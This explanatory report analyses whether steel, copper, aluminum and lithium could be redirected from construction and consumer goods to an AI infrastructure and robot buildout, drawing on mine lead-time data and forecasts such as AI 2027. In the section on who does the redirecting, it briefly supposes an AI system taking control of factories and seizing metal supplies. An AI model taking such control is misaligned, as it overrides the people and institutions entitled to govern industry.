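# Redirecting Steel, Copper, Aluminum and Lithium from Consumer Goods and Construction to AI Infrastructure

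## How metal reaches a product, and what redirection would change

Data centers, power plants, transformers and robots contain a lot of steel, copper and aluminum, and the batteries that steady their power supply contain lithium. The world produces large amounts of all four metals every year, but most of that output goes into other things, such as apartment blocks, cars, refrigerators and drink cans.

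AI infrastructure means data centers and the power plants, grid equipment and batteries that supply them. In larger scenarios it also includes chip plants, robots and robot factories. A buildout is a period in which yearly construction of AI infrastructure grows rapidly, so it would need more metal every year. A new mine takes many years to get from discovery to production, but a buildout would not have to wait for new mines if it could use the metal that existing mines, smelters and mills already produce. Redirection means sending that metal to AI infrastructure instead of its present use. How much metal could be redirected, and how soon, determines how many years a buildout could continue before the slow opening of new mines limited it.

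### One tonne of copper, from ore to building

According to the United States Geological Survey's *Copper Statistics and Information*, pure copper is usually made from low-grade ore that contains copper sulfide minerals. This ore is commonly less than one percent copper, so a tonne of metal requires more than a hundred tonnes of rock. A plant at the mine grinds the rock and floats off the copper minerals to produce a powder called concentrate, which is perhaps a quarter to a third copper.

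A smelter then melts the concentrate and burns off the sulfur. UNCTAD's *Global Trade Update* (2025) lists the intermediate products as matte, blister and anodes. Anodes are thick cast slabs, and those from one Arizona smelter weigh about 390 kilograms each and are 99.8 percent copper, according to USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026*. At the refinery, an electric current dissolves the anode and deposits the copper again as cathode, a flat sheet more than 99.99 percent pure. A growing share of copper skips the smelter. Acid leaches the metal out of oxidized ore, and a current plates it out directly as cathode.

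Cathode is the standard form of refined copper traded on metal exchanges. A rod mill melts it and turns it into wire rod, a continuous coil about as thick as a pencil. A cable maker draws the rod into finer wire and insulates it, and an electrician pulls the cable through the walls of a new building. Copper for pipes or fittings goes to a brass mill instead. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), a chapter of the USGS summaries, lists 14 rod mills and about 30 brass mills in the United States. Their output, like steel plate or aluminum sheet, consists of semi-finished products, the forms in which factories buy metal.

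Redirection would change where copper goes after it is refined into cathode, while the same mines, smelters and refineries kept running at the same rate. Cathode can go to any mill with spare capacity, and rod can still become almost any kind of electrical wire, including the wire in a transformer. Household cable suits few jobs in a data center, and once it is in a wall, it can't be recovered without stripping the building.

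### How steel, aluminum and lithium differ

According to World Steel Association's *#steelFacts*, about 70 percent of steel comes from blast furnaces and the oxygen furnaces that follow them, which use roughly 1,370 kilograms of iron ore and 780 kilograms of coal per tonne of steel. Electric arc furnaces make nearly all the rest, with scrap as a main ingredient. Steelworks cast the liquid metal into slabs, billets or blooms, then roll these into coils, plates, bars and beams. The association counts more than 3,500 grades, so steel is much less interchangeable than copper cathode.

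Steel also has spare capacity, which the other metals mostly lack. The OECD's *Global steelmaking capacity reaches new highs* shows capacity rising further above demand and describes the resulting plant utilization as unsustainably low. Where furnaces are idle, a buildout could get extra steel without taking it from other users, at least in ordinary grades and as long as ore, scrap and power are available.

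Aluminum starts as bauxite. Natural Resources Canada's *Aluminum facts* reports that four to five tonnes of bauxite yield two tonnes of alumina, a white oxide powder, which in turn yield one tonne of metal. The last step uses so much electricity that recycling aluminum takes 95 percent less energy than making it from ore. A smelter therefore needs a large and steady supply of power, as a data center does. Merrill (2026), in *Aluminum*, another USGS chapter, estimates world smelter capacity at 79.7 million tonnes a year and 2025 output at 74 million tonnes, but China, by far the largest producer, was running at full capacity. Some of the spare capacity elsewhere has since been needed to replace lost supply from the Middle East. S&P Global's *Aluminum smelter restarts to offset Middle East shortfalls* reports losses in the region, which makes 9 percent of the world's primary aluminum (metal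 smelted from ore).

Lithium rarely reaches a factory as metal. According to SMM, a Chinese firm that reports metal prices, chemical plants convert brine or hard rock into lithium carbonate or lithium hydroxide, other plants turn these chemicals into cathode powder (for one electrode of a battery, unrelated to copper cathode sheet), and cell makers build the powder into batteries. The USGS chapter *Lithium* (Jaskula, 2026) estimates that 88 percent of lithium goes into batteries. Redirecting lithium would therefore mostly mean redirecting batteries, or the powder for them, from cars to the power supply of data centers.

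### Flow and stock

Metal that the world produces or uses in a year is a flow, and metal already in warehouses or products is a stock. Redirection applies only to the flow. The two are easy to confuse, even for people who publish the numbers. World Steel Association's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026) reports that new products used 209 kilograms of steel per person in 2025. The association's *#steelFacts* gives the same 209 kilograms as the amount of steel "in use in the world today", which would make it a stock.

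The amount of steel in use must be many times the amount made each year. The association's production table adds up to about 26.5 billion tonnes of crude steel from 2011 to 2025, or more than three tonnes for every person now alive. Some of that became cans and factory offcuts that have since been remelted, but steel in buildings can last a century or two, and steel in cars lasts 15 to 20 years.

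Stocks of metal not yet in products are small by comparison. Recycling Today (2025) cites a world inventory of refined copper of about 1.54 million tonnes at the end of 2024, roughly 20 days' output at that year's rate. Drawing on stockpiles and recovering scrap faster can also supply metal quickly, as a supplement to redirection. The stockpiles include new government ones, such as the US "Project Vault" for critical minerals (USGS, 2026).

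### Why tonnages disagree

Two accurate sources can give different figures for the same metal in the same year if their figures cover different stages of the supply chain.

Crude steel tonnage is the weight of the metal when it first solidifies. Finished steel tonnage is the weight that remains after rolling and trimming, about 7 percent less in the 2025 figures. The OECD's *Steel market and industry prospects* reports demand in "crude steel equivalent", the amount of crude steel needed to make the finished tonnage.

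Refined output understates total copper use because it leaves out some scrap. Refineries process scrap as well as ore, and Natural Resources Canada's *Copper facts* puts refined output in 2024 at 27.5 million tonnes, of which 4.7 million came from scrap. But mills also melt clean factory offcuts directly, without refining them again, as McKinsey's *Chasing the lost copper* explains. That copper counts toward total use but not refined output. Natural Resources Canada quotes an estimate by the International Copper Study Group, an intergovernmental statistics body, that recycled metal met 32 percent of world copper use in 2023. If the 22 million tonnes refined from ore that year made up the other 68 percent, total use was about 32 million tonnes. This is a rough inference, but it is well above the year's refined output of 26.5 million tonnes.

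Aluminum has the same problem to a greater degree. The United States smelted only 0.66 million tonnes from ore in 2025 and recovered 3.6 million tonnes from scrap. Merrill gives two national totals, 5.7 million tonnes of "apparent consumption" and 7.7 million tonnes of "apparent supply". The 2 million tonne difference is factory offcuts, which are melted and made into new sheet, so the larger total counts some metal twice.

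Some sources report the weight of lithium alone, and others report the weight of lithium carbonate that would contain it, called lithium carbonate equivalent (LCE). Based on atomic weights, one tonne of lithium corresponds to about 5.3 tonnes of LCE. One chart in *Commodity Profile Lithium* (2026), from the Canadian policy institute IISD, uses both units.

| Metal | What the figure counts | World total, million tonnes | Source |
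|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | Crude steel produced, 2025 | 1,849 | World Steel Association |
| Steel | Finished steel used, 2025 | 1,718 | World Steel Association |
| Copper | Mine output, 2025 | 23 | Flanagan |
| Copper | Refined output, from ore and scrap, 2025 | 29 | Flanagan |
| Copper | Total use, with scrap melted directly, 2023 | about 32 | Arithmetic from Natural Resources Canada |
| Aluminum | Primary output, 2025 | 74 | Merrill |
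| Lithium | Lithium content of mine output, without the US, 2025 | 0.29 | Jaskula |
| Lithium | The same output as LCE | 1.54 | Arithmetic from Jaskula |

The share of metal a buildout would take depends on the measure used. One million tonnes of copper is 4.3 percent of mine output but about 3.1 percent of total use. The error can be larger with lithium, where dividing demand in lithium carbonate equivalent (LCE) by output in lithium content overstates the share fivefold.

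### Who does the redirecting

The redirectable share of a metal is the fraction of its yearly output that an actor could send to AI infrastructure within twelve months, under stated assumptions. It depends heavily on the actor.

A buyer with enough money can redirect metal without legal power by outbidding other users. The price rises, and the builders and carmakers who value the metal least give it up first. The buyer still has to respect contracts that others have already signed. In 2025, higher US prices drew in copper from other countries, but this did not shift it between uses. The US exchange price averaged about 9 percent above the London price, compared with less than 2 percent the year before, and analysts attributed most of the rise in the US price to uncertainty over tariffs. Flanagan estimates that US imports of refined copper rose from 903,000 tonnes to 1.7 million in one year.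 A good part of the extra metal went into storage, as US stocks rose from 123,000 to 450,000 tonnes. The episode is decent evidence that copper cathode moves quickly toward a higher price, but weak evidence that other users will go without.

A government can ban exports, take over a mine or tell mills whom to serve first, regardless of the market price. According to USGS's *Bauxite and Alumina* (2026), in August 2025 Guinea revoked a foreign-owned company's licenses to mine bauxite, the main ore of aluminum, after a dispute and gave the concessions to a state-backed company. Such orders can redirect metal only as fast as its recipients can process it. Indonesia banned bauxite exports in 2023, and its bauxite output then fell sharply; new refining capacity that could use more of the ore was still being added in 2025.

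A government's order also applies mostly within its own borders, so its effect would depend heavily on which government issued it. In 2025 China made 52 percent of the world's crude steel, about 48 percent of its refined copper and 61 percent of its primary aluminum. The United States made about 4, 3 and 1 percent, respectively. The Chinese government already steers aluminum production. SMM's *Aluminium & the Light-Metal Value Chain* (2026) describes the country's primary output as frozen under a state cap on capacity. The U.S. government could direct the metal that American mills and factories buy, but it would first have to secure imports for much of the country's aluminum and copper.

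The last kind of actor directly controls what mines, mills and factories produce and where the product goes, without having to persuade owners, pay compensation or wait for a court. Nobody has that control over world industry today. In some scenarios of very advanced AI, an AI system gains it, either because people hand over the running of factories or because the system takes control of them. Such an actor could halt car production in a week and claim the steel, copper and aluminum that the plants had on order. It could still make only the shapes and alloys that the furnaces, rolling mills and rod mills existing that year can produce.

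## The case for redirecting existing output

The case for redirection rests on the gap between how quickly an actor could reroute metal and how slowly new mines open. The people who have made it mostly study how fast robot production could grow once AI systems can do most human work, and they make it in passing, in remarks about factories and wartime economies. Assembled into one argument, it goes like this:

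1. AI infrastructure starts small. In the first years of a buildout it needs only a small share of the metal that the world already produces each year.
2. Most of that metal goes to uses that can wait. People can put off a new apartment block, car or refrigerator for a few years.
3. A determined actor can send metal from those uses to AI infrastructure faster than anyone can open a mine.
4. The same actor can start new mines at the outset and develop them while the buildout runs on redirected metal.
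5. Therefore mines do not limit the buildout in its early years. They limit it only when it outgrows what existing output can spare, and perhaps not even then, if enough new mines have opened.

The case for redirecting existing output in the early years would hold even if every new mine took thirty years to open. Delaying new purchases is also less disruptive than it seems, because the products people already own keep working. If cars last 15 to 20 years, a year without new ones leaves only about 5 to 7 percent of the fleet overdue for replacement.

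### Redirecting metal in *AI 2027*

Among the works that set out this line of thought, only *AI 2027* (2025) argues explicitly for redirecting metal. It is a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors in which AI systems far more capable than people begin to direct American and Chinese industry in 2028. In an appendix on how fast a robot economy could grow, *AI 2027* notes that countries in the Second World War converted car factories to make planes and tanks, and that this meant "redirecting raw materials from consumer products to military products". In the scenario, the same thing happens about five times faster because superintelligent AI systems manage it.

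In their account, converted factories build robots, the robots help build better factories, and this continues until the robot economy is as large as the human one. It needs its own supply of raw materials only at that point, and by then its factories have already made large quantities of mining equipment. They add in a footnote that the robot economy would at first depend on human mines. By the time it outgrew those mines, the AI systems would have found new deposits and developed new ways to exploit them, such as strip-mining the seabed. They don't think it would ever run out of raw materials, which is a stronger claim than that mines would not matter in the early years.

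The scenario's production figures are fairly modest. The United States builds about a million cars a month, and the authors guess that a tenth of its car factories, once converted, might make 100,000 robots a month. In one of the scenario's two endings, output of all new kinds of robot is on course for a million a month by mid-2028. In the other, it reaches that rate by the end of the year. The authors estimate that a robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster if it traded with the human economy.

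The case for a one-year doubling time compares a factory's weight with its annual output. Tesla's Shanghai plant produces about 1.5 million tonnes of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tonnes. But this comparison leaves out the mines, smelters and rolling mills that supply the plant, which would also have to double if the whole economy did. For a while, the mines can stay the same size if metal redirected from other uses covers the growth. The one-year doubling time therefore already depends on redirection, or on spare capacity that could do the same job.

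Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that a specific hypothesis can be worth working through even if it is unlikely. Kokotajlo's own median date had already moved later by the time they published. The redirection argument doesn't depend on the date, but *AI 2027* gives it only a few sentences and includes no tonnages of copper, steel, aluminum or lithium.

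### Converting car factories

The idea of converting car plants to make robots is older than the scenario. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman said that makers of industrial robots produced a few hundred thousand machines a year and earned tens of billions of dollars, while carmakers produced over 60 million cars and earned more than two trillion. If the car industry switched to robots and kept producing the same mass of machines, he said, it could make a billion human-size robots a year. He gave no mass per robot, but his figures imply about 90 kilograms if a car weighs 1.5 tonnes.

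Shulman also described AI systems instructing untrained workers through phones and headsets, so the early robot factories could draw on billions of human hands. He imagined a robot industry ten times the size of today's car industry, making 10 billion robots a year. He expected the robot population to double in less than a year at first, and later in months. Growing this fast is expensive, because a factory that owners normally pay off over ten years would have to earn back its cost in one. He thought larger scale, better designs and the end of wages for human mental work would roughly offset the extra expense.

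In this part of his account, he mentioned raw materials only as a cost: "You're still going to need the raw materials." He did not say where the extra tonnes would come from.

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, made the same calculation with explicit inputs. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, a total of 135 million tonnes. Todd divided that by 80 kilograms per robot and halved the result to allow for imperfect conversion, which gave about 840 million robots a year. He rounded this to a billion and thought the industry might reach it in under five years. Without the car plants, he estimated, it would take 17 years of annual doubling to go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion. He guessed that help from superintelligent AI could make the scale-up two to ten times faster than past ones.

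Both men argue for converting factories and don't mention taking metal from other users. But converting car plants would free much of the steel needed for robots, since the plants would no longer use it for cars, and 840 million robots at 80 kilograms each would weigh only half as much as the cars they replaced. The freed supply would match demand less well for metals that robots and cars use in different proportions.

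The estimates also differ in how many robots replace one car. *AI 2027* has one, Todd about nine and Shulman about seventeen. *AI 2027* in effect counts the machines a factory produces, while Shulman and Todd count tonnes. At the cautious ratio of one robot per car, metal supply is almost no constraint. Using Todd's weights, a tenth of the American car industry would forgo about 150,000 tonnes of cars a month, and the robots would need 8,000 tonnes.

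### Growth estimates that leave metal out

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from the AI research group Forethought, has the most detailed reasoning about growth rates and the least about metal. Davidson and Hadshar expect producers to move existing "physical capital" (factories and machines) into making robots, and they refer readers to Todd for how this might work. They estimate the first doubling time in two ways.

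The first compares what American manufacturing produces with what its equipment is worth. Each dollar of plant and machinery adds about 48 cents of value a year, so the equipment could reproduce itself in roughly two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could cut this time by a factor of two to four. The second estimates how soon a robot pays for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that works around the clock and is twice as productive would earn $240,000. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years, because owners would have to pay off new factories quickly, and then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace expensive human thinking. They are not fully consistent about the result, and at one point call it "a few years".

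The calculation that Davidson and Hadshar trust more leaves out metal. It uses value added, which is output minus purchases from other sectors, including ore and energy, so it assumes that supplies of both continue. In a footnote, they guess that resources won't hold growth back. They argue that shortages have never capped economic growth before because people used materials more efficiently, found substitutes or improved mining. They also cite the human body as evidence that a capable machine can consist mostly of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. They concede that resources could still be a bottleneck along the way.

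Neither reason helps much with the early years. Past economies grew by a few percent a year, so mines had decades to respond, which is weak evidence about an economy doubling every year. The point about the body matters only in the distant future. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that sunlight could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, which at 80 kilograms each would weigh as much as more than 4,000 years of today's steel output. That many robots would need other materials, but the first billion would still need copper.

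| Source | Robots per year | Mass per robot | Growth | What moves to the new use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman, Dwarkesh Podcast | 1 billion, later 10 billion | Human-size; about 90 kg implied | Doubling in under a year, later in months | Car factories |
| Todd | About 1 billion | 80 kg | Perhaps under 5 years to reach 1 billion | Car factories |
| *AI 2027* | 1.2 million from a tenth of US car plants; later 12 million | Not given | Doubling in about a year or less | Factories, raw materials, transport |
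| Davidson and Hadshar | Not given | Not given | First doubling in about a year | Factories and machines |

These four opinions are not independent, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the original argument. Todd credits Shulman with the idea, and Davidson and Hadshar rely on Todd. Kokotajlo and his co-authors link to the Shulman interview and say they basically agree with an earlier Forethought report.

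### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Responding to Todd's numbers in the discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up* on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo guessed that a wartime effort run by people could raise robot output about tenfold a year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. With superintelligence in charge, he thought the same increase would take about one year. Todd replied that even wartime America had not quite sustained a tenfold rise each year for five years.

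Another reader objected that many car plants would keep making cars, since people would still want them and would pay more as supply fell. Todd answered that converting half the plants would still give half a billion robots a year. His answer is fair and also applies to metal, because losing half the supply at these growth rates causes only a short delay.

A reader of Todd's page made a more damaging objection, that factories are rarely the bottleneck and the hard part is moving materials and parts through several layers of suppliers. The reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a skeptic similarly argues that Waymo has working self-driving cars but still needs years to build enough of them to replace most taxis. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by a co-author of the scenario, lists the usual objections,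 and its examples for the physical economy are factory construction times and regulation, but not mines.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of the research institute Epoch AI give the most thorough quantitative reply. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand exploded at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Todd's figure of a billion is at least a hundred times higher, partly because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers run the effort and leave out robots that build robots. They agree that conversion is quick, and estimate that retooling an American car plant would take 6 to 10 months. In their account, precision gearboxes limit output, while wiring and batteries are plentiful enough for ten or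 even a hundred times today's robot output.

Lithium becomes a problem at Todd's scale. He mentioned on LessWrong a suggestion that making a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's lithium production. That looks far too high. It implies nearly 3 kilograms of lithium per robot, enough to run one for about three days at today's ratio of lithium to batteries. But even eight-hour batteries for that many robots would take roughly a year of world lithium output, and redirection can't send all of a metal's output to one product.

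### What would have to be false

If a buildout's metal needs double every year, moderate errors in the estimated quantities change the timing only slightly. An actor who can redirect half as much metal as expected, or who needs twice as much at the start, reaches the limit just one year sooner. But the same growth soon makes those needs large relative to world output. Although they are small for Shulman's first billion robots, the next step in his account is 10 billion robots a year. At Todd's weight per robot, those would come to 800 million tonnes, or 43 percent of the weight of all the crude steel made in 2025.

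The claim about speed matters more than either claim about quantity, because even an actor with full control is limited to what existing mills can make. It is also the least supported claim, resting on the wartime precedent and a guess that superintelligent managers would go five times faster. Better managers could find metal, reroute trucks and rewrite orders within days, but it is much less clear that they could get more of a scarce grade out of a mill already at full capacity.

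Starting mines early matters only for the stronger claim that the buildout never runs short of metal, and faster growth makes that claim harder to defend. Redirected metal covers a limited number of doublings. Five doublings take five years if each takes a year, but only fifteen months if each takes three months, so the people who expect the fastest growth need new mines soonest. Kokotajlo and his co-authors respond by proposing AI-directed prospecting and new mining technology, but that part of their case is speculation.

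The argument also has to hold for each metal separately, since plenty of steel can't make up for missing copper. And the uses that "can wait" must not include things the buildout needs. *AI 2027* says a young robot economy would depend on shipments from the human economy but would also find much there to cannibalize. If it takes too much steel from trucks, machine tools and power lines, it slows its own suppliers. That hardly matters when AI infrastructure uses 2 percent of the world's metal, but it would matter at 30 percent.

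If gearboxes (Denain and Rivière's example), transformers or chips run short first, mine output would not limit the early buildout, but redirecting metal would not speed it up either.

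## The case that mines or finished equipment would still set the pace

Two views compete with the redirection argument. Mining analysts tend to think copper is already so scarce that mine supply would limit a buildout from the start. Many people who build data centers think metal is the wrong concern because transformers, turbines, chips, power connections and skilled workers run short first.

### How long a new mine takes

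Mining analysts start from the time it takes to open a mine, often using figures from S&P Global, a market data company. Its researcher Manalo (2024) calculated that mines opened from 2020 to 2023 took an average of 17.9 years to go from discovery to production, compared with 12.7 years for mines opened from 2005 to 2009. S&P Global (2026) gives 17.9 years for mines opened from 2020 to 2024, but Manalo's *From 6 years to 18 years* (2025) gives an average of 17.8 years for that group.

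*Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024) splits the lead times of 127 mines that opened from 2002 to 2023 into three stages. The American mining industry's trade association supported the study.

| Average years | Discovery, exploration and studies | Wait for a decision to build | Construction to startup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 127 mines | 11.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.7 |
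| Copper (34 mines) | 12.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| Nickel (13 mines) | 11.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 17.5 |

In the first stage, a company drills to find out how large and rich the deposit is, and engineers work out whether a mine would be profitable. The second stage runs from the last study to the start of construction, and Manalo says it has grown longer recently because of the time companies spend raising money and getting construction permits. Permitting falls in both stages and is not counted separately, but Manalo (2023) estimates that it takes seven to ten years in the United States and about two in Australia and Canada. At the average copper mine, almost 14 of the 16 years pass before construction starts.

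S&P Global's measured lead times for mines have grown, partly because of how it picks the mines. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) counts only mines discovered since 1990, so a mine that opened in 1999 can't have taken more than nine years, while one that opened in 2025 could have taken 35. Some of the increase since the 1990s would therefore appear even if nothing had slowed down. Over the whole period, lead times average 14 years for 203 operating mines and nearly 30 years for 29 that have gone through feasibility studies but haven't opened.

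Much of this time is spent waiting. Engineers finished studying the Bystrinskoye copper deposit in Russia in 2011, but its owners struggled to raise money and the mine didn't open until 2018. At Tampakan in the Philippines, a provincial ban on open-pit mining held up a copper and gold deposit for 12 years. The owners of Resolution, a copper deposit discovered in Arizona in 1995, cleared the biggest federal hurdle in March 2026 and still need state permits.

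An actor that directly controlled industry could skip the queues for money and permits. It would still need drilling to locate the ore before designing a mine, but it could begin with deposits that companies have already drilled and studied. For an average copper mine, that would leave about 2.4 years of construction before the first metal, and more time to reach full output. Resolution would take longer because its ore lies a kilometer underground. Known deposits hold a good deal of copper. S&P Global (2025) expects copper concentrate supply to fall 3.8 million tonnes short in 2035, and thinks the shortfall might disappear if every potential project reached production, though it calls that highly unlikely. A buyer with money but no legal power would face something much closer to the full lead time, because paying more for copper doesn't resolve the lawsuits that delay mines.

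Working mines can also grow faster than new ones can open, and the averages leave out most of this growth. Manalo excluded some satellite deposits that would use an existing mine's infrastructure. *Copper in the Age of AI*, a 2026 S&P Global study by Yergin, Pascual and colleagues, attributes 48 percent of the new copper in the project pipeline to expansions of existing mines. Freeport-McMoRan told analysts that expanding its Bagdad mine in Arizona would take three to four years and could cost about $4.5 billion, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Freeport trims copper sales outlook as Grasberg recovery advances* (2026). The expansion would add 90,000 to 113,000 tonnes of copper a year, at most just under half a percent of world mine output.

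Ten expansions of that size, all started at once, would add about a million tonnes a year. Although three to four years is quick for mining, it is slow for an AI buildout. If AI infrastructure's demand for copper doubled every year, it would be eight to sixteen times larger by the time the first expansion finished.

### What the copper forecasts assume

Yergin and colleagues make the fullest case that copper supply will fall short. They estimate demand at 28 million tonnes in 2025 and expect 42 million in 2040. Data centers are one cause of the growth, along with electric cars, power grids, weapons and as many as two billion new air conditioners in developing countries.

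Copper mine output is projected to rise from 23 million tonnes in 2025 to 27 million in 2030, then fall to 22 million by 2040 as deposits age. South American mines dug ore with about 1.3 percent copper in 2000 and only 0.7 percent recently, so they have to move almost twice as much rock for the same amount of metal. Copper recovered from discarded products would grow from 4 million to about 10 million tonnes, but total supply would still fall roughly 10 million tonnes short of demand in 2040. Other materials are not expected to fill much of that gap. Aluminum conducts only 60 percent as well as copper, so its cables have to be thicker, and thick cables can block the airflow between densely packed server racks.

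According to Canadian Mining Journal's *Copper surplus masks looming $332B mine shortfall* (2026), the research firm BloombergNEF expects the copper shortage to start sooner, in 2028, and to reach 3 million tonnes in 2035 and 20 million in 2050.

But nobody can use copper that doesn't exist, so such a gap is an estimate of how much demand will have to fall, either because prices rise or because somebody decides to cut it. The largest category of demand in Yergin and colleagues' forecast is "core economic demand", which covers construction, appliances and manufacturing, mostly the uses that redirection would cut. The forecast therefore assumes that these users keep buying, while the argument for redirection is that they would buy less. The forecast is also weak evidence against redirection in the early years, because it has existing mines producing 4 million tonnes more in 2030 than in 2025.

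They are also unclear about what the gap includes. In their main text, the 22 million tonnes for 2040 is output without any new mines or expansions, but in their chart notes, the supply figures include planned projects, discounted for the chance of failure. If the main text is right, those projects would close part of the gap.

Some analysts apply the same argument to robots. Ryan Castilloux of the research firm Adamas Intelligence told S&P Global that 10 billion humanoid robots could consume four times the world's current annual copper production. Yergin and colleagues estimate 16.5 million tonnes for the same number of robots, less than a fifth as much. Even Castilloux's figure would average a little under 30 percent of current output each year through 2040. If the number of robots grew fast, most of that demand would come in the last few years, which fits S&P Global's warning of delays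 in the 2030s.

### The copper market in late 2026

The state of the mines is the best evidence for a limit from the start. In September 2025, about 800,000 tonnes of wet material rushed into the underground workings at Grasberg in Indonesia, one of the world's largest copper deposits, and killed seven workers. finanzen.at's *Freeport’s Grasberg copper mill reaches 67% after mudslide* (2026) cites an estimate that the shutdown removed 278,000 tonnes of copper from 2025 supply, about 1.2 percent of world mine output. Freeport, which runs the mine, expects it to approach full capacity only at the end of 2027, more than two years after the accident, even though the ore body, the mill and most of the tunnels were already in place and copper was selling near record prices.

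Other large mines are also producing less. The Kamoa-Kakula mine in Congo is still recovering from an incident in 2025, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Global copper surplus to more than triple by 2027* (2026). CNN Chile's *Cochilco eleva el precio promedio del cobre para 2026* (2026) reports a 17.1 percent fall in output at Chile's El Teniente, which still faces restrictions after an accident in 2025. Cochilco, Chile's copper commission, expects the country's output to be 8.4 percent lower in 2026 than in 2025, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Chile copper outlook worsens as price forecast rises* (2026). That would be a loss of about 450,000 tonnes, more than Grasberg lost in 2025. Congo made up some of the difference, as its exports rose by about 200,000 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, based on the growth rate in finanzen.at's *Copper price jumps most since January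 as short sellers retreat* (2026).

War in the Middle East has made things worse by disrupting sulfur exports, and China banned exports as well. The Middle East makes a quarter of the world's sulfur, and about a fifth of refined copper comes from ore that producers leach with sulfuric acid, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). By July the agency was warning that the copper outlook had "worsened considerably", according to *Acid test* (Els, 2026).

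The fees that smelters charge show that mines are the narrowest point in the copper supply chain. Normally a mine pays a smelter to turn its concentrate into metal. Over the past decade, smelters added 8 million tonnes of capacity while concentrate production grew by only 3 million, so they now compete for concentrate. In November 2026 the fee for immediate deliveries to Chinese smelters fell to a record low of minus $247 a tonne, according to Investing News Network's *Copper's Sharpest Monthly Decline Since 2011* (2026). A negative fee means the smelter pays the mine for the chance to process its concentrate. Braden Harker, who directs the USGS center that compiles mineral statistics, said the same month that "in the short run, supply barely responds to price".

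The price of copper is a poorer guide. It reached a record of $14,875 a tonne in London on September 10, according to Investing News Network's *Copper Plummets as AI Bets Unravel* (2026), then fell to $12,175 by November 30 after its worst month since 2011. Speculators had given up bets on AI and on American tariffs, and the dollar had strengthened. None of that changed how much copper the mines produced. While the London price fell, Chinese importers paid a record premium of $500 a tonne above it, partly because so much metal was stored in the United States. American exchange warehouses held nearly 700,000 tonnes in September, more than twice as much as a year earlier and about nine days of world refined output.

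The market has slightly more refined copper than it needs. The International Copper Study Group forecasts a surplus of 104,000 tonnes in 2026 and 368,000 in 2027, and the World Bank found that world demand fell a little in the first half of 2026, according to finanzen.at's *World Bank lifts copper price outlook by 18%* (2026). But on Cochilco's more cautious figures, demand just 1 percent above its 2027 forecast would turn a surplus into a deficit of about 65,000 tonnes. A buildout could therefore get very little copper without taking it from other users. The small surplus makes redirection more necessary and means the price would jump if a buyer tried it, but it doesn't show that the copper can't be redirected.

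### Steel, aluminum and lithium

The argument is much weaker for steel, aluminum and lithium. BloombergNEF studied ten materials and expects long-term production capacity to fall short only for copper.

Steel has the most slack. The OECD estimates that demand fell by 2.6 percent to 1,805 million tonnes in 2025, the fourth straight annual fall, and expects only 1,812 million in 2026. American mills, which tariffs protect, were using 80 percent of their capacity in April 2026. If mills worldwide ran at that rate, about 460 million tonnes of capacity would be idle, more than three times the weight of all the cars made in a year. The real figure is probably higher, because the OECD blames excess capacity for low steel prices and weak profits across the industry, and demand in China, the biggest producer, fell by 6.9 percent in 2025. Some idle furnaces would take a long time to restart and some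 may never run again, but even a quarter of that capacity could make about 115 million tonnes a year. Iron ore is not scarce either. The World Bank expects its price to fall in 2027 because Chinese construction is weak and supply is growing from established exporters and a new mine in Guinea.

Lithium demand has grown by around 25 percent a year over the past two years, yet the price fell by 13 percent in the third quarter of 2026, partly because owners in Australia had restarted idle mines. Those mines were already built, so the 17-year lead time did not limit how fast the extra lithium could arrive. Aluminum is in between. The war has hit a region that used to provide just under a fifth of the American supply, but how fast other producers can replace that metal depends more on smelters than on bauxite mines.

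### Equipment, power and workers

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, described the second position from experience on the BG2 podcast in late 2025. He said his company now lacked power, and finished buildings close to it, rather than chips, which could end up sitting in inventory. Denain and Rivière make a similar point about robot gearboxes. Even Yergin and colleagues, who worry about copper, note that people often describe electricity as the major constraint on AI.

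A data center needs chips, transformers, a grid connection or its own power plant, and electricians to put everything together, and it can't open until the slowest of these is in place. Specialized factories make the transformers and turbines, and buyers can wait years for them. Utilities have to approve and build the connections, and it takes years to train an electrician. Extra copper would do little to shorten these waits.

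AI companies can also afford to pay far more for copper than they do now. finanzen.at's *Copper price craters as AI, tariff trades unwind* (2026) reports that Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in a single quarter. At the November 30 price, that revenue would buy about 9.5 million tonnes of copper, a third of the world's yearly refined output.

The market of 2026 fits this position better than the first one. Data center construction was booming, but refined copper was in slight surplus, and Nicholas Snowdon, who heads metals research at the trading company Mercuria, said that demand looked closer to a recession than to growth. Analysts at the bank BMO warned that if spending on data centers slowed, little else would hold up copper demand, because construction and car production were sluggish. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lack of copper is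 already holding data centers back.

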